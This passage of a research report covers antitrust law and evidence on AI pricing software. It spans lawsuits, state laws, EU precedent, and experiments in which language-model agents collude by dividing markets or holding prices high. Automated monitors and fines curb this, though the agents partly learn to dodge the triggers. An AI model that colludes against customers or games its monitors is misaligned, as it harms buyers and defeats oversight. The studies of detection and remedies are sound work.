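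In October, customers sued McDonald's in Chicago over software that recommends menu prices. They say 95 percent of its US restaurants are independently owned and should compete, but that McDonald's pressures owners to follow its "pricing engine" or risk losing their franchise. McDonald's replied that the owners set their own prices and that AI doesn't set any menu prices. In Claims Journal's *AI Pricing Lawsuit Against McDonald's Raises New Antitrust Questions* (2026), the law professor Daniel Francis doubts that the restaurants compete with each other at all, because he sees other chains as their real rivals. If Francis is right, this case will offer little guidance on software that competing brands share.

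Two ticket buyers filed the airline case in Seattle in November. Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* reports their allegation that Delta, United, American and other airlines exchanged private pricing information through a data hub run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. Their theory concerns shared data and doesn't require the airlines to have used the same model to set fares.

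### State laws in California and New York

In 2025, California passed Assembly Bill 325, which confirms that the state's antitrust rules apply to pricing algorithms. It forbids firms to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an illegal agreement, or to coerce others into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. An algorithm is "common" if two or more firms use it and it draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. They still have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, unless they allege coercion.

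New York's law covers only residential rents but is stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2025, and Multifamily Dive (2026) describes it as the first statewide ban on using pricing algorithms to set rents. It applies to software that collects prices, supply figures or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents, occupancy levels or lease terms. Unlike the RealPage settlement, the law applies whether or not the data are private.

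RealPage sued to challenge New York's rent software law, arguing that the First Amendment protects its recommendations as speech. New York's attorney general answered that the law regulates conduct, because landlords who use the recommendations create a hub-and-spoke arrangement, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026). In September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win on free speech. But the judge also wrote that a state cannot ban normal business conduct merely because software makes it easier.

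According to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, the order covers part of the law, and RealPage opposes the state's request that the judge withdraw the order. If the judge's reasoning stands, states may find it safer to ban agreements and data exchanges than to ban advice.

### European law and the OECD

The closest European precedent involves a shared booking system rather than a pricing model. In 2009, the operator of Eturas, a booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used, sent the agencies a message saying it would cap online discounts at 3 percent. It then built the cap into the system, although agencies could still offer larger discounts by taking extra steps. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that courts may presume an agency took part in a concerted practice if it knew of the message and did not distance itself from the plan. Sending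 the message did not by itself prove that the agencies had read it.

The rule did not require the agencies to talk to each other, but each had to know about the common plan. Hotels could learn of such a plan if a vendor announced that its new version would help all local hotels avoid price wars. They normally would not learn of one from a chatbot's private answer.

British law similarly bans agreements and concerted practices. In a 2016 case, the UK's competition authority fined an online poster seller that had agreed with a rival not to undercut each other on Amazon. The two sellers used repricing software to carry out their agreement, so the authority did not have to decide the harder question of whether matching prices are illegal without one.

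The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a staff background note, lists hub-and-spoke arrangements and tacit coordination among the risks of AI. It says authorities will have difficulty proving intent and deciding who is liable when software acts autonomously. It also predicts that AI will help competition in some markets by lowering entry costs for small firms. The note is neither law nor an official position of the OECD's member countries.

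### Two firms that consult the same foundation model

Suppose two hotels each ask the same chatbot what to charge. Each supplies only its own records and the rates on public websites, and neither knows what the other uses. The chatbot recommends a high rate to both, and both accept it. Existing law would probably not reach them:

- **US antitrust law** requires an agreement, and the hotels have only made similar choices.
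- **California's law** requires an agreement or coercion as well as a common algorithm.
- **New York's law** does not cover hotels. If the firms were landlords, much would depend on whether a chatbot that reads public listings "collects" data from them.
- **EU and UK law** require at least a concerted practice, and the hotels have no contact or common plan.
- **The RealPage settlement** binds only RealPage.

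The answer could change if the chatbot's vendor used one hotel's private records to advise the other, or if the hotels discussed their choice of software. Steptoe suggests firms ask whether they have communicated with competitors or the vendor about who else uses a tool. A specialist product built on the chatbot could also create a hub, even if the foundation model's developer knew nothing about it.

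The legal test doesn't fit the way shared models can raise prices. Courts look for knowledge of what rivals are using, but in the experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, copies of a model matched each other almost as often when they weren't told that their partner was a copy. Firms could therefore get much of the effect of coordinating without the knowledge that would make them liable. Economists who define collusion by its effect on prices would see a gap in the law, but anyone writing a rule to close it would have to decide what a hotel should do when independent, sensible advice happens to match its rival's.

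The present approach allows many ordinary uses. A firm may use software to forecast demand from its own sales, follow public prices or respond to a competitor's discount. The RealPage settlement also permits, within limits, models trained on several landlords' old records. If firms use a common model to make their products compatible, a court would normally apply the rule of reason, which lets it consider the benefits to customers. Firms that used the same discussions to agree on prices would not have that protection.

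### Evidence from lawsuits

Lawsuits can uncover facts that economists cannot get from price data. Contracts show what firms promised the vendor, and software settings show how hard it was to refuse a recommendation. Code can show whether a program gives weight to rivals' profits, which Calder-Wang and Kim had to infer from rents. Internal messages can show what people expected. The government alleges in its complaint that RealPage and landlords used the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships" to explain that the software would move rents in step with the market.

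Such evidence does not show what tenants would have paid without the software. According to prosecutors, one landlord told RealPage that it raised rents by more than 25 percent within 11 months of adopting the software. If rents in similar buildings without the software had risen by 20 percent over the same period, the difference would be only about 5 percentage points, and part of that could come from better forecasts. The $360 million in settlements does not measure the overcharge either. Companies also settle to avoid legal costs and the risk of losing, and US law lets successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses.

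Estimating what prices would have been without the tool requires a comparison group, as in the field studies of rents and petrol. The RealPage settlement could provide a new comparison. If rents at its clients' buildings fell relative to similar buildings after the software stopped using competitors' private data, that would be better evidence of the data's effect than a landlord's claims. But researchers would have to account for landlords who changed or dropped the software because of the lawsuits.

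## Tests of measures against collusion

Most legal limits on pricing software are too new to have had a measurable effect, so the evidence on remedies comes mainly from theory and simulated markets. A remedy should lower prices, but it may also worsen forecasts, raise production costs or narrow the choice of sellers.

### A written ban and automatic fines

*Institutional AI* compared a written ban on collusion with a system of automatic fines. In each market, two AI agents ran firms that could both make the same two products, up to 100 units in total per round. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. A product's price fell as the firms made more of it. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one product to the other.

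The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. They ran each pair 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. In the first condition, the agents were told only to maximise long-run profit. In the second, their instructions also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market by product and restricting output to raise prices. They were also warned that someone might monitor their decisions, but there were no penalties.

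In the third condition, an ordinary computer program checked the market for signs of collusion, such as high concentration, specialization and simultaneous changes in output. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and could finally suspend it from the market. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behavior. Every round, each agent received a notice with both firms' status and an explanation of how to recover.

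The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their levels in the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| **Excess specialisation** | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| **Excess concentration** | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
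| **Average score, same-model pairs** | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| **Average score, mixed pairs** | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

Fines lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations (Cohen's d) compared with no rules, and by 1.21 compared with the written ban. The effects on specialisation were about 1.5 in both comparisons, and those on concentration were 1.05 and 0.92. Scores fell in all six pairs. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs in every condition, so using two vendors gave no protection.

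The ban probably failed because agents faced no penalty for breaking it. It also included an instruction for each agent to maximise its own firm's profit, and a firm earns more per unit on the product it makes cheaply. The ban's effect was also inconsistent, with the average score falling from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok agents but rising from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

Fines deter collusion by making it unprofitable, so the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least as large as the gain. If dividing the market brings in an extra 100 and the program detects it half the time, the penalty must be at least 200. However, the threat of fines was rarely enough on its own. The program imposed 427 fines, and firms in 81 of the 90 runs received at least one warning or penalty.

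The notices may also have helped, because they included a specific instruction to diversify across products. The experiment had no condition with notices but no fines, so it can't separate their effect from that of the fines.

### Whether the fines helped customers

The scores measure how firms divide production between them and do not take prices into account. This experiment copied an earlier one by Lin and co-authors, in which firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If two firms each favor a different product in this way, the earlier experiment's demand figures give a price of 57.50 for each product, compared with about 63.30 in the competitive equilibrium. The market would score as severely collusive even though customers would pay less than under competition.

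Firms' profits fell by 16 percent with fines, but part of that drop was the fines themselves. The program also used specialisation and concentration to decide when to impose penalties, so the scores on those two measures partly reflect firms learning to avoid its triggers.

Dividing the market also lowers production costs, because the lower-cost firm makes each product. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 27 units of its costlier product, which adds about 270 per product per round to production costs. A rule that makes firms diversify gives up this saving, so it is worthwhile only if customers gain more from competition than the extra production costs. The experiment didn't measure whether they do.

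### Telling agents not to collude

A written instruction worked far better for Keppo and colleagues, who told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion without saying how. In the two-firm market they used, each unit costs 1 and the competitive price is 1.47. The instruction lowered the average price from 2.31 to 1.04 with two patient agents, and from 2.00 to 1.05 with one patient and one short-sighted agent. The average ended near the competitive price, at 1.44, only when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices. Each average comes from five runs.

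This instruction may have worked where the ban didn't because the tasks differed. A seller with one product can avoid collusion by cutting its price, but in the two-product market an agent had to make more of its less profitable product. The choice of model is a weaker explanation, because GPT-5 Mini was also the model that divided the market more under the ban.

The studies also measured different things. If firms under the ban had responded by making more of their favored product, customers would have paid less, but the score could still have been severe. Neither study tried its instruction in the other's market, so these explanations are untested.

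Prices near cost also differ from normal competition. Under the market's demand formula, if two firms both charge 1.04, each earns about a tenth of its competitive profit, and either could more than triple its profit by raising its price to 1.33. The instruction seems to have stopped the agents from pursuing profit at all, and a firm that noticed would probably delete it. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction and that checking for it currently seems impractical.

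### Marketplaces that reward low prices

An online marketplace can influence prices without changing sellers' software, because it decides which offers shoppers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, tested two rules that give more exposure to sellers who cut their prices. They explain both rules in a 2020 draft.

Under "price-directed prominence", the marketplace shows shoppers only a fixed number of the cheapest offers, so it needs to know only current prices. Sellers who compete will cut their prices to cost to be shown, and in theory shoppers gain even if the marketplace hides up to about 63 percent of products. But if sellers keep colluding, shoppers lose because prices fall too little to make up for the smaller choice.

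Suppose a marketplace has two sellers but displays only one of them. By the draft's formulas, competing sellers would cut their price from 1.47 to 1.00, and consumer surplus would rise by about 40 percent. A cartel would cut its price only from 1.92 to 1.80, and consumer surplus would fall by about 11 percent.

The rule can also make a cartel less stable. If four sellers charge the same price and the marketplace shows one at random, each expects a quarter of the cartel's profit. A seller that cuts its price slightly takes all of that round's profit but earns nothing once the others retaliate. Cheating therefore pays unless sellers value next round's profit at least 75 percent as much as this round's. Sellers whose software changes prices every hour would easily meet that condition, so the rule may not break up their cartels.

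A dynamic version of the rule takes past prices into account. A seller that cuts its price keeps its extra exposure in later rounds, as long as it doesn't raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This makes it harder for the other sellers to punish the cut. In theory, this prevents collusion even among sellers who care almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

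Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on Q-learning programs. The simple rule lowered prices, but not always by enough to make up for the lost variety. Shoppers' surplus sometimes rose by more than 35 percent under the simple rule and by more than 75 percent under the dynamic rule. According to the published paper, rules of this kind work by preventing the programs from taking turns at making sales. But the rules also favor some sellers over others, and shoppers still see fewer products. Language models might respond differently from Q-learning programs.

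A marketplace operator may not want the rule that is best for shoppers. In simulations reported in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023), a recommendation system designed to maximise the platform's revenue kept prices relatively high, even when sellers sought only to maximise unit sales. Johnson and colleagues found that rules that help consumers can also raise a platform's profit, depending on how the platform earns its money.

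Some coordination between sellers' programs lowers prices. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated programs that set prices and bid for advertising. The programs learned to bid less for ads and to charge less than the competitive price, which increased total demand and the sellers' profits. Measures that stop this kind of coordination could therefore raise prices for shoppers.

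### Auditing a seller's prices

A regulator could instead check whether a seller's prices make sense for a firm that competes. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose such an audit, which doesn't require access to the pricing program. They argue that a neural network's code reveals little about its behavior, and that simulated tests can miss collusion that appears only in the real market.

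For each price the seller charged, the auditor estimates how much more a different price would have earned in the same rounds, with rivals' prices unchanged. The average missed profit is called "calibrated regret". In the price game from the start of the report, if both firms price high, each earns 3 but could have earned 3.5 by undercutting the other, so its regret is 0.5. If both price low, neither could have earned more by changing only its own price, so the regret is 0.

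The audit allows firms' prices to move together. Hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher, and still pass. The audit therefore doesn't penalise better forecasts, even when rivals share them. But it could catch two firms that accept the same high recommendation without an agreement, which existing law would probably miss.

The auditor needs the seller to provide its prices, its sales, the probability with which the software chose each price, and a plausible range for its costs, but doesn't need rivals' data. It relies on random variation in the software's prices to estimate sales at other prices. If the software charges a certain price a tenth of the time, the auditor counts each sale at that price ten times.

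The original audit worked only if the software tried each available price at least occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes that requirement. If a seller never tries a price, the auditor assumes the highest sales at that price that the other data allow, so missing data count against the seller.

Hartline and colleagues also show why the auditor must examine each price separately. A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned from one fixed price. They construct a market in which two sellers pass that test while charging more than the competitive price much of the time.

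The audit needs a great deal of data. Suppose a seller uses ten prices, each at least 5 percent of the time, and the regulator tolerates regret of up to 5 percent of the highest price. By the paper's formula, about 290 million rounds are enough to guarantee 95 percent reliability. That figure covers the worst case, and the paper's simulation used only a million rounds. But even a million hourly price changes would take more than a century, so the method is better suited to large online sellers than to local hotels.

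The test is also less reliable when the auditor is unsure of a seller's costs. In the simulation, two Q-learning sellers had costs of 0.10 and 0.20 and usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost, its estimated regret was about 0.012. If its cost had been 0.30, its regret would have been about 0.003 at the same prices. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry and requiring vendors' software to record the costs that clients enter.

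A seller can also fail the audit by pricing badly without colluding. The agents that charged 1.04 after being told to avoid collusion would have high regret, because each could have earned much more by raising its price. A failed audit is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence of collusion when the price is low.

### Four changes a vendor could make

Vendors could also redesign their products. None of the studies described here measured both how much collusion a design change prevents and how much useful coordination or forecasting is lost, so the table combines results from different settings.

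| Change | Evidence on prices | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate objectives for each client** | Removes the reason to protect rivals' profits, but agents that maximise only their own profit can still price high | Clients lose help with choices where all of them gain from matching |
| **Separate client data** | Prices fell when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices | Less accurate forecasts |
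| **Added randomness** | Lower prices in theory, if it makes sellers' advice differ enough | Less reliable advice and more failures to match |
| **A mix of vendors** | No reliable reduction | More failures to match |

Giving the software a separate objective for each client would probably sacrifice the fewest benefits of a shared model. It could still forecast demand for each client, but it would ignore how that client's prices affect rivals' profits. This would address the joint-profit pricing that Calder-Wang and Kim inferred from rents, but not high prices like those that the agents in Fish and colleagues' study reached while acting separately. A vendor could still use a common objective for choices such as data formats, where compatibility between firms also helps customers.

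Separating client data has a bigger drawback, because pooled records may improve forecasts. The best experimental support for separation is Keppo and colleagues' test of unequal data. However, the prices they hid from one agent are often public, and the RealPage settlement still lets software use public rents. Keppo and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Bimpikis and co-authors, which shows that limiting firms' data about *consumers* can harm those consumers when the firms compete.

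Adding randomness involves a similar trade-off. In Cao and Hu's theory, noise reliably lowers prices in the price game only if it makes the two sellers' advice differ more than a third of the time. In the standards game, that much noise would leave the firms with incompatible products just as often. A vendor could avoid this by adding randomness only to prices, and varying each client's price independently would also produce data for an audit. Raising a model's temperature may not be enough, because even at the highest settings, copies still matched each other more often than people did.

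Mixing vendors has the weakest support as a measure against high prices. It showed no reliable benefit in Lee's markets or among the pairs in *Institutional AI*. A drawback is that different models match each other's choices less often than copies of the same model do. Less matching helps only where firms need to make different choices, as when employers screen the same applicants.
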